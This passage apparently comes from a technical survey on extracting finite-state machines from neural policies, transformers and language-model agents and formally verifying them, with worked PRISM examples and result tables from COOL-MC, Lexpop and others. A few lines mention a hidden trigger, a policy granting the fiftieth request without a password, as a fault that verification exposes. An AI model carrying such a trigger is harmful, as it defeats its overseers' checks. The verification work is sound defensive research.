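If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, the environment model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process with a function that assigns an observation to every state. Adding a finite-state controller turns the POMDP into a Markov chain over pairs of environment and memory states, as with the corridor robot. The controller's actions depend only on its memory and the observation, but the model checker also tracks the true state, so a rule can involve facts the agent never sees.

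The robot in the earlier example moves on from the middle cell with probability 0.9 and turns round when its sensor reports "end". Suppose there is an open staircase beyond the west end, and 1% of moves from the middle slip in the wrong direction. Without slips, the robot never falls. With slips, it can move from the middle to the west end while its memory is still *east*, with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The sensor then reports "end", so the robot turns round, moves west and falls down the stairs.

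Storm can also read models in the PRISM language, in which the chain looks like this:

```
dtmc
module robot_in_corridor
  cell : [0..3] init 2;  // 0 fallen, 1 west end, 2 middle, 3 east end
  mem  : [0..1] init 1;  // 0 west, 1 east
  [] cell=2 & mem=1 -> 0.1:true + 0.891:(cell'=3) + 0.009:(cell'=1);
  [] cell=2 & mem=0 -> 0.1:true + 0.891:(cell'=1) + 0.009:(cell'=3);
  [] cell=3 & mem=1 -> (cell'=2) & (mem'=0);
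  [] cell=3 & mem=0 -> (mem'=1);
  [] cell=1 & mem=0 -> (cell'=2) & (mem'=1);
  [] cell=1 & mem=1 -> (cell'=0);
  [] cell=0 -> true;
endmodule
label "fallen" = (cell=0);
```

In each line, the condition before the arrow selects the pairs the line applies to, and the part after the arrow lists the possible changes and their probabilities.

The query `P=? [ F<=100 "fallen" ]` returns the probability of falling within 100 steps, which is about 21%. The query `P<=0.05 [ F<=100 "fallen" ]` checks whether this probability is at most 5%, and it returns false. Without the 100-step limit, the probability of falling is 1, because the robot never stops patrolling and every trip east carries a 1% risk. The same controller never falls if the environment model leaves out that risk.

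### When the check fails

If the rule forbids an event outright, the model checker returns a violating run. The engineer feeds the observations from this run to the policy, one at a time, and compares its actions with the machine's.

If the policy takes the same actions up to the violation, the fault is real, at least in the modelled environment. The robot's fall is an example. After the observations "middle" and "end", a policy for patrolling the corridor will turn the robot west, whether it has reached the east end or slipped to the west end. More training cannot fix this because the observations are identical in both cases, so the robot needs a better sensor.

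If the policy chooses a different action from the machine at some step, the violation is a false alarm and the run is a distinguishing input. L\* uses this input to correct the machine, and the engineer repeats the check. If the machine was built from the hidden state, the engineer can split the group of vectors where the machine and the policy diverged.

A symbol can stand for many raw observations, so if one raw sequence does not reproduce the violation, the engineer should try others. A single sequence that reproduces it is enough to prove the fault. Replaying a confirmed violation in a simulator or on the real system is also worthwhile, because the environment model may allow events that cannot happen.

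If the policy is stochastic, the engineer compares the probabilities that the machine and the policy assign to the actions in a violating run. Suppose the run needs three particular actions, to which the machine assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the policy assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.001. Together, the actions have a probability of 10% in the machine but only 0.02% in the policy. The violation is possible in both, but it is far less likely under the policy than the machine indicates.

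When a probability bound fails, the engineer can simulate the policy and compare its failure rate with the machine's, since there is no single run to replay. If the model checker computes a risk of 21% but the policy fails in only two of 1,000 simulated runs, the machine or the environment model is wrong.

### When the check passes

If the machine passes the check, the engineer can keep the policy in use and try to infer its safety from the machine's. That inference requires a very small bound on the abstraction error, such as the 0.0003 per step in the example with a 5% limit.

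The alternative is to deploy the machine instead of the policy. Abstraction error can then make the agent perform worse, but it cannot invalidate the proof. For example, if the two-state machine replaces the network that grants the fiftieth request without a password, the deployed agent no longer has that fault.

The guarantee still depends on the environment model. As Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note, provable guarantees apply to the model, not to the actual system. The deployed machine also needs the mapper to turn raw observations into symbols. If the mapper is an image classifier that overlooks a pedestrian, the machine will act correctly on the wrong symbol. Every blank entry in the transition table needs a defined action, because the machine will eventually encounter situations absent from the recorded runs.

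A policy can itself pass an exact check and still have a weakness. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The environment model came from about 17,000 patient records, and in this model the policy achieved the highest possible survival probability. Gross then measured how the policy's decisions changed when individual inputs were missing, and found that they depended mainly on earlier doses and much less on the patient's changing condition. The policy may have learned to continue whatever treatment was under way, which could fail for patients unlike those in the records.

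### More memory or more training

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, built a loop around the replacement approach. They extract a controller from a recurrent network, check it and, if it fails, decide whether to improve the controller or the network:

1. Train the network on runs of a policy that sees the full state of the environment. The network itself receives only the observations.
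2. Insert a quantised bottleneck with *B* three-valued neurons before the network's output layer.
3. Run the modified network and tabulate its memory codes, as Koul and colleagues did. The output layer supplies the action probabilities.
4. Combine the controller with the POMDP and check the rule in PRISM.
5. If the rule fails, collect the critical pairs of environment state and memory state, meaning those that matter most for the failure.
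6. Measure how undecided the controller is in these pairs, then either add memory or retrain.

The measure in step 6 is entropy. If the controller chooses action *a* with probability μ(*a*) and there are *k* actions, the entropy is

*H* = −Σₐ μ(*a*) · logₖ μ(*a*).

Normalized entropy is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. With four actions, a controller that chooses one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has a normalized entropy of about 0.12.

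If the average entropy over the critical pairs is above a threshold, the network is probably guessing in situations that its training did not cover. Carr and colleagues then retrain it on new runs that start in the critical states. If the average is below the threshold, they increase *B*, on the assumption that the controller has too little memory to tell situations apart. (One sentence in the paper's outline gives the opposite rule, but the introduction and the worked example agree on this one.)

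In their example, three states produce the same observation, and the agent must reach its goal with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory state that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its entropy is 0, so the procedure adds memory. A controller with two memory states can alternate between up and down and satisfies that requirement.

The entropy test is only a heuristic. A badly trained network can be confidently wrong, and more memory will not help it. An agent that cannot tell two states apart may do best by choosing at random, so high entropy does not always mean that it needs more data.

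Carr and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of grid problem, with ten rounds of retraining each. In the Maze and Grid problems, the value is the expected cost of reaching a goal, so lower is better. In Navigation, it is the probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle. The last column shows the better result from two existing solvers that compute near-optimal policies.

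| Problem | Environment states | Memory states | Controller's value | Best solver's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1) | 11 | 2 | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Maze(5) | 23 | 3 | 13.29 | 12.04 |
| Grid(4) | 16 | 7 | 4.20 | 4.13 |
| Grid(5) | 25 | 9 | 5.91 | 5.42 |
| Grid(25) | 625 | 16 | 35.32 | none |
| Navigation(4) | 256 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Navigation(20) | 160,000 | 9 | 0.98 | none |

They report values within 2% of the optimum and say the extraction method scales to problems up to three orders of magnitude larger than the solvers can handle. The 2% figure holds for most of the problems that have a solver's value for comparison, but the controllers' costs were 10% too high in Maze(5) and 9% too high in Grid(5). The claim about scale is roughly right, since the largest Navigation problem has 625 times as many states as the largest problem that either solver could handle. On small problems the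 solvers were much faster, taking 0.3 seconds or less for Maze(1) compared with 80 seconds for the extraction method.

An earlier version of the method used a memory structure designed by hand. On Grid(25), its controller had an expected cost of 531, compared with 35 for the extracted one. The extracted controller had fewer memory states (16 instead of 24), so what the memory stored mattered more than its size.

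### Lexpop

Lexpop, a system by Hudák and colleagues, trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, extracts a controller from it, and computes the controller's exact value in Storm. The network does not have to imitate a policy with access to the full state, which helps Lexpop handle larger problems.

Hudák and colleagues compared two extraction methods on the same recorded runs, totaling over a million steps. One was Alergia with a χ² test instead of the loose Hoeffding test, which separates memory states better but produces slightly larger controllers. The other was their self-interpretable surrogate network, limited to three memory states. Before recording the runs, they removed from the policy's choices any actions that were impossible in the current state, so the controllers imitate a slightly altered policy.

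The table shows the average of the middle half of ten training runs. The first four problems measure reward and the last three the probability of success, so higher is always better. SAYNT is an existing solver, run with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

| Problem | Environment states | Network (estimated) | Alergia controller | Alergia memory states | Surrogate controller | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
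| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 20 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 | 6 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −7.36 | −8.07 | 5 | −7.70 | −10.45 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 | 11 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

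The controllers built with Alergia lost up to about 10% of the networks' reward, and those built with the surrogate lost up to about 5%. On the five largest problems, both kinds of controller still beat SAYNT. The poor result on rocks-16 comes mainly from training, because the network itself scored far below SAYNT.

A small loss in value can determine whether a controller satisfies a safety rule. On intercept-16, the network's estimated success probability was 1.00, and the controllers' were 0.98 and 0.99. If the rule allowed a failure probability of 0.5%, both controllers would violate it, while the network might well satisfy it. A verified controller can also be unsafe, since the exact failure probability for the controllers on the drone problem is 42%.

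### Checking a whole family of environments

Since a small change in the environment can reverse a verdict, Hudák and colleagues extended Lexpop to families of POMDPs that differ in their probabilities and rewards. The agent isn't told which member it is in. In each round, Lexpop trains the network on a small set of members and extracts a controller. The tool PAYNT then finds the member in which this controller does worst, and Lexpop adds that member to the training set. The controller is guaranteed to do at least as well in every other member of the family as it does in this worst case.

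They tested this on seven families of 140 to 12,000 members. In a drone problem, the surrogate's controllers had a worst-case success probability of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for RFPG, an earlier method. In a problem with moving obstacles, the worst-case scores were −87 for the surrogate, −159 for Alergia and −2,114 for RFPG. However, they had to restrict RFPG to a single memory state on both problems because it was otherwise too slow. RFPG did better on two small problems, with 86 and 380 states.

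The search for the worst case was essential. When the team instead added random members of the drone family to the training set, training became unstable, and the extracted controllers did far worse in the worst case than the network did on its training members. Extraction was also harder than for single environments, and Alergia's results were unstable on the moving obstacles.

### Repairing a controller that fails

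An engineer who replaces the policy with a finite machine can also change single entries in the machine. Retraining changes a network everywhere and can introduce new failures. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method for controllers that divide a continuous state space into cells and assign one action to each cell.

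Blocking only the last action before an accident is not enough, because if a car is already going too fast to stop, every available action leads to a collision. The method ReachECO starts with an over-approximation of the states that the controller can reach. If this includes an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different action at the step before. If none works, it goes back another step and searches for a safe continuation that is one step longer. Two failures may require different actions in the same cell, so it must find a set of changes that resolves all the failures together. It then changes only the affected cells and resumes the check at the earliest step that the changes could influence.

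ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated control tasks. A certified controller is safe if the model of the system's dynamics is correct. ReachECO can also return "unknown". This does not prove that the controller is unsafe, because the over-approximation of the reachable states may include states that the system never reaches.

### Checking while the machine is still growing

Carr's method and Lexpop check a finished controller. An engineer who wants to find faults in the policy itself can start checking much earlier. In 2018 Mayr and Yovine adapted L\* with random sampling to neural networks, limiting the number of states and the length of membership queries to ensure that learning ends. Khmelnitsky and colleagues also checked every hypothesis against the rule during learning, which exposed far more violations than extracting the whole machine first.

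Khmelnitsky and colleagues' method adapts black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis had developed for finite-state systems. It is fast partly because it searches for only one kind of error. When a rule forbids accepting certain inputs, and the machine obeys the rule and accepts everything the network accepts, the network obeys the rule too, even if the machine also accepts other inputs. When a hypothesis passes the check, the method therefore samples only for inputs that the network accepts and the machine rejects. Inputs that the machine accepts and the network rejects matter only if they cause a false alarm, and the replay then corrects the difference.

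As a result, the machines can stay very small. For the networks that recognise chains of contact, the rule was that each person in a chain must have met the next at some time. Checking every hypothesis found violations with machines averaging two states, compared with 124 when the machine was extracted before checking. Each violating input contained only two people, so it showed directly which pair the network had wrongly accepted as having met. Violating inputs found by random testing had an average length of 13.

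A pass takes more work than a quick failure. Khmelnitsky and colleagues allowed an error of 0.05% with 99.95% confidence, which requires about 16,600 random inputs for the first hypothesis alone. The algorithm may also never finish, and they tested it only on networks that accept or reject sequences. They consider extending it to Mealy machines straightforward, but left that and agents that interact with an environment to future work.

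### Methods that skip extraction

If the policy has no memory, a model checker can use it directly. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that queries the policy state by state to build the exact Markov chain formed by the policy and its environment, with no abstraction error.

The chain is often much smaller than the full environment model. In a taxi problem, the environment has 8,576 states, and the policy reaches 252 of them. In a problem with two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the full model has about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. Fixing the policy's choices left 29 million transitions. COOL-MC took 52 minutes to build this chain and Storm took four minutes to check it, but the check failed on a 12 × 12 grid.

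In this version, COOL-MC treated a stochastic policy as if it always took the most likely action. Gross and Spieker later removed this simplification, but building and checking the chain for Crazy Climber then took 22 minutes instead of two and a half.

COOL-MC can also account for imprecise sensors. If a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool permits every action the policy would take at any of these levels, and computes the best and worst possible outcomes.

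With a recurrent policy, each state of the chain would have to include the hidden state, and every new history could add another hidden vector. Even with two possible observations per step, there are over a million histories of 20 steps. The exact method is therefore practical only for short runs, unless many histories lead to the same vector.

Some methods prove properties of a recurrent network from its weights. One approach copies the network once for each time step, producing a feed-forward network whose size grows with the length of the run. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids this growth by searching for an invariant, a condition on the network's memory that holds at the start and after every step. The invariant reduces the problem to verifying a network without recurrence, and the paper's prototype was orders of magnitude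 faster than earlier methods. According to Khmelnitsky and colleagues, the method still verifies properties only within a fixed time interval.

Testing requires neither the weights nor an environment model. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) look for dangerous situations before involving the agent. A search algorithm tries actions in the game, backtracking whenever it fails, until it finds one successful run. The points on this run where it had to backtrack are "boundary states", where a wrong action makes failure unavoidable. If the game is random, the algorithm repeats each action. For example, 22 repetitions are enough to see an outcome of probability 0.1 at least once with 90% confidence.

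Each test replays the successful run up to a boundary state and then lets the agent take over for 40 steps. Tappler and colleagues tried this on agents that play Super Mario Bros. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of the tests, while one with a larger set of actions failed 38%. Every test begins in danger, so these are not failure rates for normal play. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a computing cluster. A policy with memory would also need to receive the observations from the replayed part, so that its hidden state fits the situation.

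*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reuses the logs from safety tests to train a second agent, then compares it with the original from many starting positions. Wherever the second agent earns more reward, the original has made an avoidable mistake. The paper reports an average of 2,518 such cases per environment across five environments. The method requires no safety rule, but a missed reward is not necessarily a danger.

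### When extraction is worth its cost

The methods differ in the policies they can handle and in what a pass covers.

| Method | Suitable policies | What a pass covers |
|---|---|---|
| COOL-MC | No memory, discrete states and actions | The policy, in the environment model |
| Search-based testing | Any that the engineer can run | The tested situations |
| Extraction, policy stays in use | Any with a usable alphabet | The policy, up to the abstraction error |
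| Extraction, machine replaces the policy | Those that a small machine can imitate well enough | The machine, in the environment model |

For a policy without memory and a discrete environment model of moderate size, extraction only adds error, so COOL-MC is the better choice. When there is only one rule to check and the policy takes little compute to run, the engineer should first test the policy directly. If testing exposes a fault within minutes, the engineer doesn't need to extract a machine.

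Extraction is most useful when the policy has memory and the engineer can deploy the extracted machine. In Lexpop's experiments, extraction took between two and eight minutes after about 23 minutes of training, and it caused a modest loss of performance. This loss may be unacceptable in applications where the last few percent of reward matter more than a proof.

If the policy has to stay in use, the extracted machine is mainly useful for finding faults. When the machine passes a check, it is hard to apply that result to the policy without a tight bound on the abstraction error.

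## Extraction from transformers trained on formal languages

Grid extraction, clustering and partition refinement all use a recurrent network's hidden state, a fixed-size vector that determines how the network will respond to any further input. A transformer has no such vector because it computes each output from the whole sequence so far. It can cache intermediate results for earlier symbols, but the cache grows with every step. If an engineer treats one of the transformer's internal vectors as the state, two sequences that share this vector may still lead to different outputs later.

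Methods that use only inputs and outputs, such as Muškardin and colleagues' winning entry in the TAYSIR competition, avoid this problem, but they can miss inputs that a search through the hidden state finds quickly. Two papers from 2024 therefore look for something in a transformer that can replace the hidden state. Both use regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise, so that the extracted machine can be compared with the correct one.

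### The last vector as the state

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activations just before the output layer as the state. They argue that a transformer that recognises a regular language must compute the automaton's state in some form, even if it does so in one pass over the whole sequence. They then run Weiss and colleagues' search with these states. To find where another symbol leads, they run the transformer again on the longer sequence. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) notes that earlier theoretical work similarly connected output vectors with automaton states.

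Their transformers were small, with one layer, vectors of 16 numbers and four attention heads. For each of seven languages, they trained three transformers on 10,000 binary strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100 symbols. After every symbol, the transformer had to output the state of the correct automaton. The table shows average results for the last ten positions of the test strings.

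| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's agreement with transformer | Runs that recovered the correct machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Position on a line of two squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Position on a line of three squares | 95% | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, one level | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, up to two levels | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
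| Starts with 1 | 65% | 65% | 2 of 3 |
| Parity (an odd number of 1s) | 46% | 50% | 2 of 3 |

When the search returns the correct machine, its output differs from the transformer's wherever the transformer makes a mistake. On the line of three squares, for example, the transformers were wrong at 5% of the late positions, and the machines reproduced none of these errors.

On Parity, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and by the end of the test strings they did no better than guessing. Two of the three extractions still returned the correct two-state machine within a quarter of a second, while the third hit the 30-second limit and returned a large machine. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds the right automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language, but on Parity it also found the right automaton when the transformer had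 not. The search had compared the automaton with the transformer only on short strings before accepting it.

The training task also made extraction easier than it would be for a policy. A transformer trained to output the state must encode it in its last vector, whereas a policy only has to output an action. If two histories call for the same action now but different actions later, the policy may produce almost identical last vectors for them and store the difference at earlier positions.

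Extraction was more informative when Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that obeyed the language's rule. For the language of only 1s, the transformers' accuracy on the late positions of mixed test strings fell to 0%, and the extracted machines agreed with them completely. These machines had no state for strings that had already broken the rule, which explained the failure. An agent trained only on successful runs could similarly lack a state for runs that have already gone wrong.

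### Extracting from an imitator

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, train a recurrent network to give the same answers as the transformer and to end each string in a hidden state close to the vector from which the transformer computes its answer. They then use Weiss and colleagues' method to extract a state machine from the recurrent network. They tested this on 16 languages with BERT, a transformer that reads a whole string and classifies it.

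| Languages | Transformer's agreement with the correct answers | Machine's agreement with transformer |
|---|---|---|
| (aa)\*, (abab)\*, Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7, binary numbers divisible by 2 or by 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets, up to two or four levels | 98% and 96% | 99% and 95% |
| Tomita 3 | 92% | 97% |
| Tomita 5 and 6, binary numbers divisible by 3 or by 5 | 48% to 53% | 69% to 76% |
| Parity | 50% | 99.6% |

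Here (aa)\* means "aa" repeated any number of times. The correct automata typically have fewer than ten states, but the machines extracted for languages that the transformer had not learned well had around 30. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer had memorised sequences instead of learning the rule. But a machine that differs from the transformer on a quarter of strings is weak evidence for any explanation of how the transformer works.

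Adriaensen and Maene object that the machine describes the recurrent network rather than the transformer, and that the extra network is unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues can reply that they measured agreement with the transformer itself, so the last column is valid regardless of how they built the machine. They also have evidence that matching the internal vectors helps. When they trained the recurrent network on the transformer's answers alone, the machine's agreement with the transformer fell from 97% to 93% on Tomita 3, and from 76% to 51% on Tomita 6.

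This answers the objection for typical strings but not for rare faults. L\* sends its queries to the imitator, so they cannot reveal a rare fault in the transformer that the imitator did not copy. If the imitator has a fault that the transformer lacks, an engineer can expose the false alarm by replaying the violating run on the transformer. To reduce the risk of missing a fault, the engineer can send all membership queries to the transformer and use the imitator only to suggest inputs.

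On Parity, the imitator agreed with the transformer on only 50% of strings, but the machine extracted from the imitator agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. A possible explanation is that the transformer gave almost every string the same answer, and L\* stopped early at a one-state machine that happened to give that answer too.

### Inputs that the learner never tries

*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* extracts grammars, which, unlike finite automata, can describe brackets nested to any depth. The original version of its algorithm assumes that the network rejects every string with unmatched brackets, so it never tests the network on one. For a transformer trained on balanced brackets, this version returned the correct two-rule grammar.

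The paper then changed the algorithm to test unmatched strings too, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 tested. The new grammar agreed with the old one on every string in a random sample of strings with matched brackets, so comparing the two on such strings would not have revealed any problem. The equivalent mistake with an agent would be to leave malformed requests out of the alphabet on the assumption that the agent ignores them.

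### Which machines a transformer can represent

The languages that the transformers failed to learn are not star-free. A language is star-free if an *aperiodic* automaton recognises it, meaning one in which repeating any input sequence eventually stops changing the state. In the approval policy, for example, a second approval in a row changes the state, but a third does not. Parity isn't star-free, because every further 1 flips the state.

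*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves the result in its title for transformers that have no position information and whose attention heads each read from a single earlier position. BERT differs from this idealised type, but the theorem fits Zhang and colleagues' results fairly well. Eight of their languages are star-free, and the transformer learned all of them to at least 95%. The other eight include all five that it failed to learn. The clearest exceptions are (aa)\* and (abab)\*, which it learned perfectly although they are not star-free. BERT's position information may explain this, because a string's length determines whether it belongs to (aa)\* and mostly determines whether it belongs to (abab)\*.

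*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides automata into four levels, each containing the one before. It illustrates the levels with the ways a program can change a variable.

| Level | Typical change | A type of network that can handle the whole level |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set a value once | Softmax transformers with fixed precision |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite with a new value | Gated DeltaNet, basic version |
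| Soluble | Add 5 to the current value | Transformers that average over equally relevant positions, with precision that grows slowly with length |
| General finite | Swap two variables | Gated DeltaNet, extended version |

Some newer language models combine attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer whose extended version can flip the sign of stored values. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, the averaging transformers cannot go beyond the soluble level.

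These theorems show where an exact small machine could exist for inputs of every length. They do not guarantee that training will find it, and they do not exclude dangerous behaviour. For instance, they allow the trigger of 20 approvals, which is aperiodic because further approvals make no difference after the twentieth.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised softmax transformers without position information, the information about the first *k* symbols that affects later outputs fits into a number of bits proportional to log *k*. The number of states a machine needs to match such a transformer on inputs of up to *k* symbols therefore grows only as a power of *k*, not exponentially. The power depends on the transformer, and if it is 10, inputs of 100 symbols could still require 10²⁰ states.

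### Shortcuts that work up to a certain length

A recurrent network simulates an automaton one symbol at a time. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that a transformer can compute the same states with far fewer layers than there are symbols. Each input symbol defines a function from old states to new ones. One layer can combine the functions of neighbouring symbols in pairs, and each later layer can combine the results in pairs. The number of layers therefore grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and ten rounds of pairing are enough for 1,000 symbols.

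For soluble automata, the number of layers need not grow with the length of the input. To compute parity, one attention layer can average over all symbols, which gives the share of 1s and thus their number. The next part of the network decides whether that number is odd. But in the general construction this part has to grow with the input, so a network of fixed size is correct only up to some maximum length. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training leads to shortcuts for a wide variety of automata, and that these shortcuts work poorly on lengths not seen in training.

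The 2026 hierarchy paper tested this by training networks of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 changes to variables, then testing them on up to 64,000. Transformers with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent position, kept working up to about ten times the training length. Those without position encoding got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. On sequences with swaps, neither kind of transformer fully learned the task even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet made no errors on the first three levels at any length tested, but on swaps its extended version also began to fail at about ten times the training length.

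Leading commercial models have a similar limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the two lower levels, but on increments and swaps their performance fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

An engineer who extracts a machine from a transformer should therefore state the maximum input length for which the machine matches the transformer, and run equivalence tests up to that length. In Adriaensen and Maene's Parity experiment, testing a few random strings of 100 symbols would have shown that the two-state machine did not match the transformer.

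Wording can matter as much as length. The hierarchy paper presented the same sequences of changes in six text formats. On the lowest level, small pretrained models were almost perfect in one format and close to chance when the variables were spreadsheet cells. If a mapper for a language model always uses the same wording for a symbol, the extracted machine may be correct only for that wording, so the repeatability test should include several wordings.

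### Writing the state down

A transformer can track state step by step if it writes the current state into its output after every input. It can then compute the next state from the last written one and the new input, as a recurrent network does. Liu and colleagues found that training on these written states, with attention biased towards recent symbols, easily leads transformers to this solution and makes up for the weaknesses of shortcuts.

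*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) looked for the automaton inside transformers that write out their reasoning and track states almost perfectly. For pairs of prompts that lead to the same state, it measured the overlap in active neurons by dividing the number active on both prompts by the number active on at least one. It also compared prompts that lead to different states, and concluded that the transformers reproduce the automaton even at the level of individual neurons.

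Extraction is much easier when the transformer writes out its states, because the engineer can read them directly. The engineer still has to confirm that the transformer uses the states it writes, for example by changing one and checking that the later outputs change to match.

### Accurate predictions without coherent states

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests a model's states without extracting a machine. Its tests use the principle behind the rows in L\*'s table, that two histories lead to the same state if the same continuations are possible after both. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after each. The *distinction* test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model distinguishes them by the continuations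 it allows.

Checking only whether a model's next symbol is legal can be very misleading. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

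Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths computed with slightly altered distances, or random walks. For the last column of the table, each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by another legal turn chosen at random, and the model had to find a route from there to the destination.

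| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Without detours, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. Detours led to histories that were rare in training, where performance depended on whether the models had the right states. The model trained on random walks had much more varied training routes and performed well with detours, although it still treated many equivalent histories differently.

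They found the same problem in language models from 2023 and 2024 that solved seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored 21% on compression, and compression scores across the eight models ranged from 8% to 53%.

If a model fails the compression test, a faithful extracted machine will have more states than the true map, because the model behaves differently after histories that should be equivalent. An engineer who checks the true map instead, because the model predicts almost every turn correctly, will miss what the model does after a detour. The tests also require the true automaton, so they suit games and street maps better than most agents' environments.

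Extraction can also find state structure that training did not create. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden process with four states, sorted their activations into four clusters and estimated the transition probabilities between them. The error measure was 0 for a perfect match and about 0.36 for random states. When each visible symbol gave strong evidence about the hidden state, the error was 0.114 for trained transformers and 0.120 for untrained ones. With weaker evidence, trained transformers had clearly lower error than untrained ones (0.221 compared with 0.271), and with very weak evidence neither kind did better than random.

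Even an untrained network's activations depend on recent symbols, and in the easy case those symbols nearly determine the state. A machine built by clustering activations therefore needs to be compared with one extracted the same way from an untrained copy of the network. X also replaced activations with others from the same cluster or from a different one. In the easy case, replacements from a different cluster changed the output much more than those from the same cluster, which is evidence that the clusters matter to the network's computation.

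### Probabilistic automata from language models

A language model gives a probability for every next token, so an extracted machine should do the same. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, define when such a finite machine exists and give an algorithm that finds it with queries. Two histories belong to the same state if the model's next-token probabilities are equivalent after both, and remain equivalent when the same continuation is added to each, whatever that continuation is. The engineer decides what counts as equivalent, for example probabilities that round to the same level. Without rounding, almost every history of a real language model would need its own state.

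Programs often restrict what a language model may write, such as to digits or a fixed list of words. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) run the model alongside an automaton that sets the probability of forbidden symbols to zero. Their algorithm, Omit-Zero, never compares histories on continuations that cannot occur, which saves queries and can merge more states. They tested its speed on random automata with ten symbols and 250 to 1,000 states. On the largest, it was about 24 times as fast as the standard version.

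They then applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which had to write numbers between 0 and 1. In one test, they used the ten digits as the alphabet and limited learning to 30 seconds. They drew 10,000 numbers from the machine and from GPT-2, and statistical tests found no significant difference in the numbers or their lengths. In another test, they used all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens as the alphabet and limited learning to 300 seconds. The distributions of numbers still matched when sorted into ten intervals, but clearly differed with 20. The lengths also differed.

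Another experiment shows how much the mapper affects the result. It recorded the two subjects GPT-2 ranked most likely after "The man was trained in" and after "The woman was trained in". With one way of splitting text into tokens, they were medicine and engineering for the man, and medicine and business for the woman. Changing a setting that controls whether a word begins with a space gave art and mathematics for the man, and art and engineering for the woman. GPT-2's weights were the same in both cases, so a machine extracted with one setting cannot be used to check a system that runs with the other.

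## State machines of language-model agents

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and what has happened so far, then writes a message or calls a tool, such as a database search, and the result is added to what it reads next. Each L\* query would require running a whole episode of the agent's work with customers, files or websites. Current research therefore rarely uses L\*-style queries and instead extracts state machines from logs of agents' tool calls.

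### The cost of querying an agent

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes 42 kinds of step in one set of simulated customer-service tasks for a telecom company, and the machine for a single language model has 40 or 41 states. With *k* = 42 symbols and *n* = 40 states, the *kn*² term in the query count of the best active algorithms is about 67,000 membership queries.

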